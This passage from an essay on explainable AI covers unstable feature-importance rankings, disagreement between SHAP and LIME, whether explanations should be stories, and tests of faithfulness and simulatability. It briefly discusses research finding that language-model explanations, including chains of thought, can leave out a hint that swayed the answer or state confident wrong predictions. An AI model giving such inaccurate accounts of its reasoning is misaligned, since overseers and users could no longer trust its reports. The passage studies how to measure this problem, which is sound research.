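|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1 / (1 − ρ²) | Each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the feature used first leaves little for the other to explain |
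| Lasso (a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero) | infinite | It keeps one feature and drops the other |
| Random forest | approaches 1 as trees are added | Each tree is trained separately, so the choices even out |

These are rough predictions. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula for boosted trees predicts that one feature will be used 5.3 times as often as the other. In simulations, the ratio was only about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. Caraker and colleagues explain most of the gap for single-split trees by noting that one split captures about 64 per cent of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to about 2.1. The figure for lasso assumes that it always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group, but real lasso models often keep several, especially when the correlation is modest.

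This instability is easy to find. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48 per cent of the time across 50 boosted models. Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 per cent of the datasets, three or more of the 20 models ranked at least one correlated pair in the opposite order from the rest. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43 per cent of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

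Correlated features have an unstable ranking only if they are also similarly important, although the paper's subtitle says that no ranking works "under collinearity". In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but no pair was unstable, because age contributed about three times as much. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) shows that stability also varies with the type of model. When its models were retrained, the five highest-ranked features of the boosted trees and the random forest stayed mostly the same, with average overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76 (shared features divided by all the features on either list). The average for a simple neural network was only 0.38.

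Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH. A developer trains about 25 models with different random seeds, averages their scores, and reports features as tied when the difference between them is within the noise. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, it reduced flips from 19 to 4 per cent. The order of the breast cancer pair still flipped 30 per cent of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had only 50 models available, so the averages they compared may have been identical. Under their formula, the number of models needed is about 120.

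A more basic limitation is that DASH describes the training procedure, whereas a bank rejects an applicant using one particular model. The scores for that model can be correct even if another seed would have produced different ones. If the applicant wants to know why this model's output led to her rejection, stability across models the bank never used is irrelevant. Stability matters more to a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, or to an applicant who objects that the main reason for her rejection was a matter of chance. Caraker and colleagues recognise the difference, and for debugging they recommend showing the single model's scores next to the average, with a warning.

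Choosing a different kind of model can change the scores more than retraining does. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP values for models that made identical predictions, across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35 per cent of the comparisons. Agreement was high between tree models and much lower between tree models and linear ones. However, the study counted predictions as identical if they gave the same yes or no. Two models that both approve an applicant would count as identical for that applicant, even if their outputs for other applicants were quite different. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect real differences between the models, which scores should reveal. In the freight study, whose models were within four percentage points of each other in accuracy, the average overlap between their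 top five features was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five.

Models can also appear to agree because the scoring method misses differences between them. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 almost equally accurate models of wine quality, and LIME gave them all the same top feature for every test case. The dataset is simple, so the models may really have agreed, but across both of the paper's datasets LIME tended to pick the same dominant feature for every model, while SHAP preserved more of the variation between them.

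### Disagreement between scoring methods

Two methods can produce different scores for the same model and prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite an influential comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, reports similar disagreement in a case study on German credit data. TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME didn't always agree on how strongly a range of feature values pushed the prediction, or even in which direction.

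*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares overall feature rankings for a credit-risk model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between their orderings of those eight was only 0.43, which is not clearly better than chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, reports that changing the settings of one method can have a similar effect.

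Sarpong and Commey reply that most such comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and remove features in the same way. Disagreement indicates a fault in a method only if the methods pass these checks and still disagree, or if the same method gives different results when run twice with the same settings.

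Disagreement between methods can be useful because it can reveal a joint effect that the scores conceal. For Model A, which has such an effect, LIME's scores differed from the Shapley values and changed with the weighting. For Model B, LIME gives exactly 0.4 and 0.3 under any weighting, because B is a sum of separate effects and a linear fit reproduces it perfectly. *GRANITE* (2026) develops this idea into a method that looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. It traces disagreement to interactions and correlated features.

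*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* rejects averaging the two rankings to settle a disagreement, because the result depends on how the scores are scaled and matches neither method's definition. DASH avoids that problem by averaging a single quantity over many models. Agreement between methods does not prove that a ranking is adequate. In Model A, Shapley values and LIME both place income above debt, but neither shows the joint effect.

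## Why might an explanation need to be a story?

Some critics of feature scores hold that even a correct and stable list of contributions doesn't explain an output, because it leaves out how the contributions are connected. In *Narrative Explanation*, Velleman (2003) illustrates this view, which he ends up opposing, with an example from the novelist E. M. Forster. "The king died and then the queen died" reports two events, but adding that the queen died of grief also tells readers why the second event happened.

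Cedro and Martens ask for the same kind of connection in explanations of credit models. They draw on psychological research into what people want from an explanation and philosophical work on when a story explains something.

### Contrast, selection and audience

The psychological research reached computer science mainly through Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) summarises Miller's view that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the person explaining picks a few of the many causes and takes the listener's beliefs and expectations into account.

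People who ask why usually leave the contrast unspoken. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of Willie Sutton, who was reportedly asked why he robbed banks and answered that that's where the money is. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

A contrast can also make a question easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper by Miller and colleagues, takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the point that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of P. Feature scores also have a contrast, since the baseline takes the place of Q. But the developer chooses the baseline, and it may not be the alternative the reader has in mind.

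Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people work out the missing alternative. They gave 200 participants 15 short scenarios, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose what someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" meant, for example why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the first group's choices, compared with 33 and 37 per cent for the other two.

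Four language models did the same task. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two small models matched in 6 and 5, while guessing among the three options would match in 5 on average. Newer models may do better, but a language model that turns scores into a story can evidently answer a different question from the one asked.

The listener's purpose also matters. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes developers looking for faults, professionals using the outputs, auditors checking for fairness and compliance, and people affected by the decisions. *Explanation for Whom?* (ICML 2026) observes that a developer and a regulator can read the same plot of feature scores and disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness and stability can't settle their disagreement, because the two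 readers have different questions and these properties describe only how the explanation relates to the model.

The ICML paper proposes a record of a single decision that gives each legitimate question its own marked answer and shows any divergence between the answers. This supports fitting explanations to questions, but that is only part of the case for narrative, and a single storyline is a poor way to present several answers that diverge.

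### What makes a story explanatory

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. *A Theoretical Framework for Narrative Explanation in Science* (Norris, Guilbert and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this with a cannonball fired horizontally at 1,000 feet per second from 64 feet above the ground. Gravity brings it down in two seconds, so it lands 2,000 feet away.

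A story can seem to explain an outcome that nobody could have deduced. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, a mayor develops paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so nobody could have deduced that the mayor would, yet his syphilis seems to explain it. Hempel replied that a sequence of events explains an outcome only if it at least tacitly assumes lawlike connections between its stages. Wesley Salmon later required instead that the events in the story be causally relevant to the outcome. Cedro and Martens base their rule for narratives on Salmon's version, but their automatic measure of it counts phrases such as "as a result", which a writer can add whether or not the cause is real.

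Norris and colleagues treat narrative as a matter of degree. They list eight elements: particular events, a narrator, the reader's desire to know what happens, past time, structure, agency, purpose and a reader. They suspect that events, past time and agency matter most. The writer Primo Levi described a carbon atom's path from limestone through a vine leaf and into a human body, and Norris and colleagues find that the atom's lack of agency makes his account feel less like a story.

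On one account, a narrative explanation traces a unique event back through the events that led to it, but rarely makes that event predictable. Such explanations suit questions like why bighorn sheep evolved in the Rocky Mountains. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, likewise finds them especially prominent in the historical sciences. The flight of one cannonball doesn't need a story, because general laws explain it.

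A credit model's output can be explained the way a physical law explains a cannonball's flight. The model's function serves as the law, the application supplies the conditions, and the same application always produces the same output. A story is better suited to explaining the model's development, since somebody collected the data and trained the model once, in a particular order.

Narrative can help when a model's full workings are too large to take in. A random forest's output follows strictly from its trees, but nobody can grasp hundreds of them. Siegel's *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* rejects the view that explaining something with a model also amounts to understanding it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation* points out that people often answer why-questions with stories full of concrete detail, although most theories of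 explanation favour abstract relationships.

### What readers infer about a model

Readers also add to any explanation they get. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) analyses these additions using folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday categories people use to make sense of each other's actions. Its main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall.

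| Folk concept | In the crash |
|---|---|
| Representation cause: a fact that affects how the actor represents the world | Debris covers the camera near a 20 km/h sign |
| Internal representation: how the actor represents the world | The software classifies the sign as 50 km/h |
| External cause: a fact that affects only the outcome | A hidden bump throws the car off the road |
| Contrast case: the alternative that shows what a cause did | With a clean camera, the car reads the sign correctly |

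A complete explanation covers all of these. If any of them is missing, readers tend to fill it in themselves, often by imagining what they would have thought in the actor's place.

A heat map leaves readers to fill in much of the explanation themselves. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with the word "Mexican" highlighted. The highlight identifies a representation cause, but it doesn't show how the model represents the word or what alternative the word is being contrasted with. One reader may think the model responds to the country and expect a different result for "Best Indian". Another may think it responds to the type of food and expect a different result for "Best fish", though the highlight supports neither prediction.

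A natural-language explanation can describe how a model represents an input without identifying what caused that representation. For example, "because it has whiskers" describes how an image classifier represents a picture of a cat, but the classifier may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. If so, it will make the same mistake on pictures with grass and no cat. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, more strongly when the explanation was in natural language.

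As a remedy, Jacovi and colleagues propose a complete causal narrative, together with a way for readers to try out contrast cases. This is more specific than asking for fluent prose, but its standard of success is weak. They count an explanation as successful if the reader's picture of the model is coherent, meaning that a reasonable search finds no behaviour that contradicts it. They do not require correctness. Almost any story will seem coherent to a loan applicant who sees only one decision, whereas a developer who can run thousands of cases may well find a contradiction.

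### The case against stories

Velleman argues that a series of events is a story if it arouses emotions in the audience and then resolves them, whether or not the events cause one another. In an example from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys, and a statue of Mitys later falls and kills the murderer. The murder doesn't cause the statue to fall, but the two deaths make a good story because the second resolves the audience's indignation at the first. Causes and effects can also follow one another forever without reaching an ending.

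The audience then knows how it feels about the events and thinks it also knows how they came about. In Velleman's words, "it mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure." This is especially dangerous because people treat a good explanation as evidence, and they tend to believe the more coherent of two conflicting accounts. That is reasonable if the coherence comes from causes, but not if it comes from a familiar pattern of feeling. Velleman therefore warns against celebrating the role of storytelling in court.

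Velleman's examples are histories, tragedies and trials, which have much more emotional pull than a five-sentence text about a credit score. But an applicant who has just been refused a loan has feelings that a neat account could settle. Velleman also accepts that stories normally contain causes and that audiences can avoid the error. His argument therefore shows that a reader's sense of having understood is poor evidence that a narrative is true, not that credit narratives are false.

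Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, collects further objections from critics of narrative in social science. They argue that stories rarely make their causal hypotheses explicit, seldom mention alternatives, and almost never make clear which evidence favours one hypothesis over another. They also object that stories focus on what individuals intended, when larger structures may offer a better explanation. Prescott-Couch still defends narrative, arguing that long, immersive works such as Matthew Desmond's *Evicted* train readers' skills and attune them to the social world. A short text about a random forest isn't immersive, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

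A story can mislead through what it leaves out, even when every sentence is true. Norris and colleagues cite the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who observed that storytellers choose events using assumptions, often unstated, about which ones are causally relevant. Cedro and Martens list 11 features for the German Credit data, but their example narrative covers five without mentioning the rest. A table of the top five scores omits just as much, but unlike prose without numbers, it lets a reader who knows the baseline output and the model's output subtract the five scores from the difference and see how much is missing.

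A model may also have no reasons for a story to report. Jacovi and colleagues note that many AI systems, neural networks in particular, have no symbolic system of beliefs and desires, so the "correct" intention behind an output may not exist. Writing that the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount treats a random forest as an agent, but leaving out such sentences removes one of the elements that Norris and colleagues consider most important to a story.

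### One refusal, explained both ways

Suppose Rosa applies to a lender that uses the decision-tree version of Model A and grants loans when the model's output is above 0.5. She has high debt and no steady income. The lender refuses her, and she asks why.

| Application | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's own: no steady income, high debt | 0.15 | refuse |
| Steady income, high debt | 0.15 | refuse |
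| No steady income, low debt | 0.15 | refuse |
| Steady income, low debt | 0.9 | grant |

With the average output of 0.2 as the baseline, income and debt each have a Shapley value of −0.025. Together they account for the drop from 0.2 to Rosa's 0.15. But an output of 0.2 would also have meant a refusal, so these values explain why Rosa's output is slightly below average, not why she was refused a loan.

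An applicant whom the lender accepted makes a better baseline. Compared with someone who has a steady income and low debt, Rosa scores −0.375 on each feature, and the two scores add up to the whole drop from 0.9 to 0.15. This comparison matches her question, and the two features are correctly scored as equally important. But because the features have a joint effect, the scores still don't show what would help. A steady income alone would leave her output at 0.15 rather than raise it by 0.375.

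A narrative based on these scores might say that the lender refused Rosa because her lack of a steady income lowered her chances and her high debt lowered them further. This addresses the refusal directly, but "further" is wrong because the missing income alone lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.15, and adding the debt doesn't change it.

A single tree, unlike a forest, has a real sequence of steps, so its story can be more accurate. The tree tested for a steady income, found none, and returned 0.15 without testing Rosa's debt. Every step is true, but she would probably conclude that a steady income would get her the loan. With her present debt it wouldn't, and the story leaves out that cause.

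A good answer is that this lender requires both a steady income and low debt, and Rosa has neither. This one-sentence answer is contrastive, selective and in words, but it isn't a story because it recounts no events. The evidence comes from running the tree on changed applications. Changing both features gets Rosa the loan, and changing either one alone doesn't. The answer therefore also fits the interventionist view of explanation, which Siegel describes as requiring that if X explains Y, intervening on X can change Y in a predictable way. With 20 features, finding such a sentence would take far more runs, and several different sentences might be true.

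Rosa may have other questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, separates asking why a model made a decision from asking why the decision would differ for another input. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, adds requests for a feasible change. Neither the scores nor the stories show whether Rosa could find steady work and pay off her debt, or justify requiring her to do both. The tree's only favourable output rests on 10 past applicants, and the lender chose the cutoff of 0.5.

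## What makes an explanation faithful, in numbers or in words?

Running the lender's decision tree on changed versions of Rosa's application confirmed that the lender requires both a steady income and low debt. Most tests of faithfulness work similarly. Nobody can compare an explanation with a model's reasons directly, so researchers derive a prediction from the explanation, change the input and see whether the output changes as predicted. But one explanation can yield several predictions, some right and some wrong.

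### Three tests and how they conflict

Let *s(x)* be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it chose. An explanation may be a list of feature scores, φ, or just a set of features, *R*, that it names as reasons. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common tests:

infidelity = average over changes *I* of [ φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only *R* kept)

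comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with *R* deleted)

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effects of changing the input. The tester chooses a range of changes. For each one, the predicted drop in the output is φ·I, the sum of every feature's score times the size of its change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops. Models A and B both have Shapley values of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt. Removing one feature at a time lowers Model B's output by exactly 0.4 and 0.3, so the infidelity is 0. The same removals lower Model A's output by 0.6 and 0.5, so both predictions are off by 0.2 and the infidelity is 0.04.

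The other two tests appeared in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that pick out parts of a text as reasons for their answers. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the named features remain, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named features are removed, so a high value is good. A tester can apply both tests to a list of feature scores by first reducing it to a set of the top few features.

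Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and a review contains both. An explanation that names only "superb" passes the sufficiency test, because that word alone preserves the output. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because "moving" still preserves the output when "superb" is removed. If the classifier instead requires both words, the same explanation fails sufficiency and passes comprehensiveness.

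Either of Rosa's two problems is enough for a refusal. The other applicant has a steady income and low debt, and needs both to be accepted. The table shows tests of an explanation that names only income, with any value removed from one applicant replaced by the other's.

| | Rosa, refused | The other applicant, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score for its decision | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Score with only income kept | 0.85 | 0.15 |
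| Score with only income replaced | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0 | 0.75 |

An explanation that names both features passes both tests for each applicant, but it doesn't show that one decision needed both features and the other needed only one. Naming every feature in an input also passes both tests, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length. *ERASER* averages the results over several lengths, from the top 1 per cent of tokens to the top 50 per cent.

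*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers use human-written rationales as a gold standard, although explanations similar to them may not have high sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Both measures depend on the model, so if a classifier relies on punctuation, a sensible human rationale will correctly score low.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict on a single output. Their invented model has four features and a score of 20, and removing a feature never raises the score. They compare three lists of feature scores:

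| Top two features in the list | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list is the best on one test. The first list perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features come last on the other two tests.

### One relation, incompletely specified

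Shanklin and colleagues explain these conflicts with a framework in which every test makes three choices:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here *e* is the explanation, and the distribution ν determines the changed inputs on which the tester runs the model. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each input, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. The paper rewrites eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of them are below.

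| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | the input after each of a range of changes | squared gap between predicted and actual drop | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | the input with random sets of features replaced | predicted drop paired with actual drop | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the named features | size of the drop | single comparison |
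| Sufficiency | the input with only the named features | how much of the score remains | single comparison |
| Insertion | a blurred image, with the top-ranked pixels restored step by step | the score at each step | average |

Changing one of these choices can reverse the result even when the test is the same. In Model A, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0 when the tester removes one feature at a time, which is better than the Shapley values' 0.04. If the tester also removes both features together, the Shapley values predict that drop exactly, while the other scores predict 1.1 instead of 0.7. The average infidelity is then about 0.027 for the Shapley values and about 0.053 for the other scores.

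Tests of faithfulness might disagree for three reasons. Their designers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, make one loose concept precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second. All eight tests check whether the explanation is right about the model's outputs. They differ in how they interpret the explanation, which usually leaves its exact claim about those outputs open. "Income" on a list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on income or that income was enough for it. Faithfulness is therefore a single relation between explanation and model, but its definition is incomplete until the explanation's purpose is specified. Shanklin and colleagues work through one example, the notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse.

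This is convincing for the tests they examine, but those tests share a standard partly because of how they chose them. Their framework allows only tests that use a fixed model's outputs, so it excludes tests based on the rival concept that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. They accept that such rival concepts are possible and limit their conclusion to feature scores and selected features.

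Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that one list of scores can be the best on ten faithfulness tests at once, and they train a network to approximate it. But their proof assumes that there is an ideal list whose summed scores correctly rank every possible set of removals by effect. When features have joint effects, such a list may not exist. Suppose Rosa also has a late payment on her record, and correcting it alone would raise her output by 0.1. Correcting her income or her debt alone would do nothing, but correcting both would raise it by 0.75. The late payment needs a higher score than the debt because correcting it alone does more, but the debt needs a higher score than the late payment because correcting income and debt does more than correcting income and the late payment. No list can satisfy both. The theorem therefore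 doesn't settle the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which arises in either-or cases.

### Agreement and validity

All these tests also assume that the model's output on a changed input is informative. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this assumption explicit by defining faithfulness with two conditions. An explanation is faithful relative to a chosen family of changes and a tolerance ξ if it satisfies both:

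1. **Agreement.** The change in output that the explanation predicts is within ξ of the change that actually occurs, or |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
2. **Validity.** The changes are of a kind that the model met in training.

Agreement resembles infidelity, but it sets a limit on each error instead of averaging them. When the tester removes one feature at a time with a tolerance of 0.1, the Shapley values agree with Model B but not with Model A.

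Validity is harder to achieve. A sufficiency test may reduce a review to two words, and a test on images may cover half a photograph in grey. If the model never saw such inputs in training, its output shows how it extrapolates and may reveal little about how it used the words or pixels in the original. If the output changes sharply after words are deleted because the text no longer reads like a review, almost any explanation will look comprehensive.

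Researchers have tried several remedies. Sun describes tests that perturb the model's representation of a token instead of deleting the token. ROAR retrains the model on data without the features being tested, but the results then concern a different model. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts with some tokens masked, so masked inputs resemble its training data. This makes the test valid, but it may also change what the test measures. A model trained to fill gaps can sometimes infer a missing word from its neighbours, so masking a word that mattered may have little effect.

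Madsen and colleagues wrote this definition for a model designed to satisfy it. Applied strictly, the definition would invalidate most deletion tests on existing language models. A more practical reading is that a result deserves less weight the further the changed inputs are from anything in the training data.

An explanation in words must also describe a model's components accurately. Madsen and colleagues call this semantic faithfulness and distinguish it from causal faithfulness, which concerns a component's effect on the output. In their example, a component labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its score can correctly predict what happens when someone turns the component down, even though the label is incomplete. A column called "age" rarely raises this problem, but a sentence about a model's internal state can be wrong about what the state represents or how it affects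 the output.

### Testing free text

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness work because the reasons are parts of the input. If an explanation highlights "superb", a tester can delete that word and run the model again. But if the explanation is a sentence such as "the reviewer clearly enjoyed the film", there may be nothing to delete, because its words may not appear in the review. Sun gives this as the reason free text needs different tests.

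The usual way to test a natural-language explanation is to edit the input and compare the effect with what the explanation says. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a version in which a program looks for a word or phrase that changes the model's prediction when added to the input. The model then explains its new prediction, and the explanation fails if it doesn't reflect the addition. Across the datasets and models in the paper, the program found such a failure for 37 to 59 per cent of the inputs. These figures are not an estimate of how many explanations are unfaithful, because the program searches for failures and the test covers only one kind. The paper also has a counterpart to sufficiency, which builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. This is possible only when the reasons are easy to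 turn back into an input. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it was possible for at most 4,487 of 10,000 cases.

A tester can also start from the text and edit the factor it names. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the language model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Its explanation gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. One possible explanation is that the parameter names caused the error. If so, changing the names without changing the arithmetic should remove it. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 with the names `a` and `b`. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

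The repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by 15 points or less. They treat only these measured effects as established, and the written explanation as a hypothesis, because it may be partly wrong or leave out other causes even if its main prediction succeeds.

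Other kinds of statement need other edits. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a job candidate is a missing fact, a tester can supply the fact and see whether the choice changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses this test and, as a control, also inserts other text of the same length, since any extra text might affect the choice. It also mentions FaithLM, a method that contradicts the stated explanation and rechecks the prediction.

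Editing a named factor has the same weakness as comprehensiveness. The text "refused because she has no steady income" would fail for Rosa, even though it names a sufficient reason. A text that states the whole rule, such as "both are required", avoids this problem, but many texts are less definite. "Her income played a role" doesn't imply any particular result, so the tester has to decide what would count against it. Editing only the factors in the text also can't reveal one that the text leaves out, so the insertion test is still useful.

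Some researchers object that such tests measure only a model's self-consistency. Sun reports the argument that a model's explanation can match its behaviour even if different internal computations produced the explanation and the answer. The objection is strongest if faithfulness concerns the internal computation. Someone who only wants to know whether the parameter names caused the error can rely on the experiment, whatever process produced the explanation. Sun also trained models to do better on particular tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, and found that the gains didn't consistently carry over to other tests. This supports the view that a result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others.

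### Simulatability as a common test

A test that covers tables, sentences and rules alike has to avoid depending on their format. Simulatability does this by measuring how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's outputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the following procedure:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
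2. The tester chooses a counterfactual, such as a similar patient of a different age.
3. A predictor, usually another language model, sees the first question, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.
5. The model answers the counterfactual, and the tester compares both predictions with its answer.

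The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A gain of 0.09 is more impressive if there was little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation produced 30 per cent of the possible improvement. A value of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the explanation lowered accuracy. The measure becomes unstable when the predictor is already nearly perfect, so that a fall from 0.98 to 0.97 gives −0.50.

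The main argument for simulatability is that it scores every format on the same scale. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls it a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. Infidelity also scores predictions, but it makes them by adding up feature scores, so it can't use a sentence about a joint effect as a person or language model can. Simulatability also measures something users want, because people often read an explanation of one output to learn what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues point out that it doesn't rely on tricking the model, either. Many tests of language models plant a misleading hint and check whether the explanation mentions its influence, and these tests become uninformative once hints no longer mislead models.

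The main weakness is that the result also depends on the predictor. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models examples of a text classifier's predictions with explanations and asked them to predict its output on new texts. Explanations made little difference, apparently because the predictors mostly classified the texts themselves. On several datasets, a predictor that saw only the text and the names of the classes agreed with the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that classified every text correctly would have agreed with it only 50 per cent of the time. To reach 70 per cent, the predictor must also have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes.

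The gain formula subtracts what a predictor can do unaided, but it can't distinguish an uninformative explanation from one the predictor didn't use. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" forces predictors to use the explanations, but Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. They tested one that only said that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and likewise for the other classes. It beat every genuine method of its kind, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation in every comparison, testing more of the classifier's errors and using several predictors. Their own predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

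Stronger predictors don't always benefit more from explanations, however. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An explanation that improves one predictor's accuracy may therefore reduce another's.

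The choice of counterfactuals matters just as much. An explanation that correctly identifies age as decisive doesn't improve the predictor's score if age is the same in every test case. If the cases differ too much from the original, they test other knowledge. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The predictor then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends on the model's estimate of the bill's weight, and the explanation doesn't mention that. They therefore use real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Even then, a perfect gain is impossible if the model answers inconsistently. They estimate that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 0.78 for Qwen3-32B.

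An explanation can also help someone predict an output while leaving out one of its causes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a chain of thought may contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the answer and still omit a hint in the prompt that influenced the answer. The paper suggests that this may be incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, since any short text leaves something out. This is a fair defence of a summary, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the hint had an effect.

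The problem is worse if the explanation gives the wrong cause. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores income. Of 100 test applicants, 50 live in those postcodes, and 40 of these have low incomes, compared with 10 of the other 50. The explanation "the model refuses people with low incomes" is false, but an observer who believes it will predict 80 of the 100 decisions correctly. If guessing would have got 50 right, the explanation's normalised gain is 0.60. A tester could expose the error by changing only the applicants' incomes, because none of the decisions would change. Mayne and colleagues object to relying on single changes because such changes miss joint effects, as they would for Rosa. A tester therefore has to change features both separately and together to find out which ones caused a decision.

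## What changes when feature scores are rewritten as text?

Text written from feature scores can misstate the scores or repeat faults already in them. Misstatements are easier to find, because a checker can compare the text with the table of scores.

Most systems that verbalise scores follow the same steps:

1. A model produces an output, such as a predicted house price.
2. A scoring method, usually SHAP, produces a table of features, values and scores.
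3. A template or a language model turns the table into text.
4. A person or a program checks the text against the table, though some systems skip this step.

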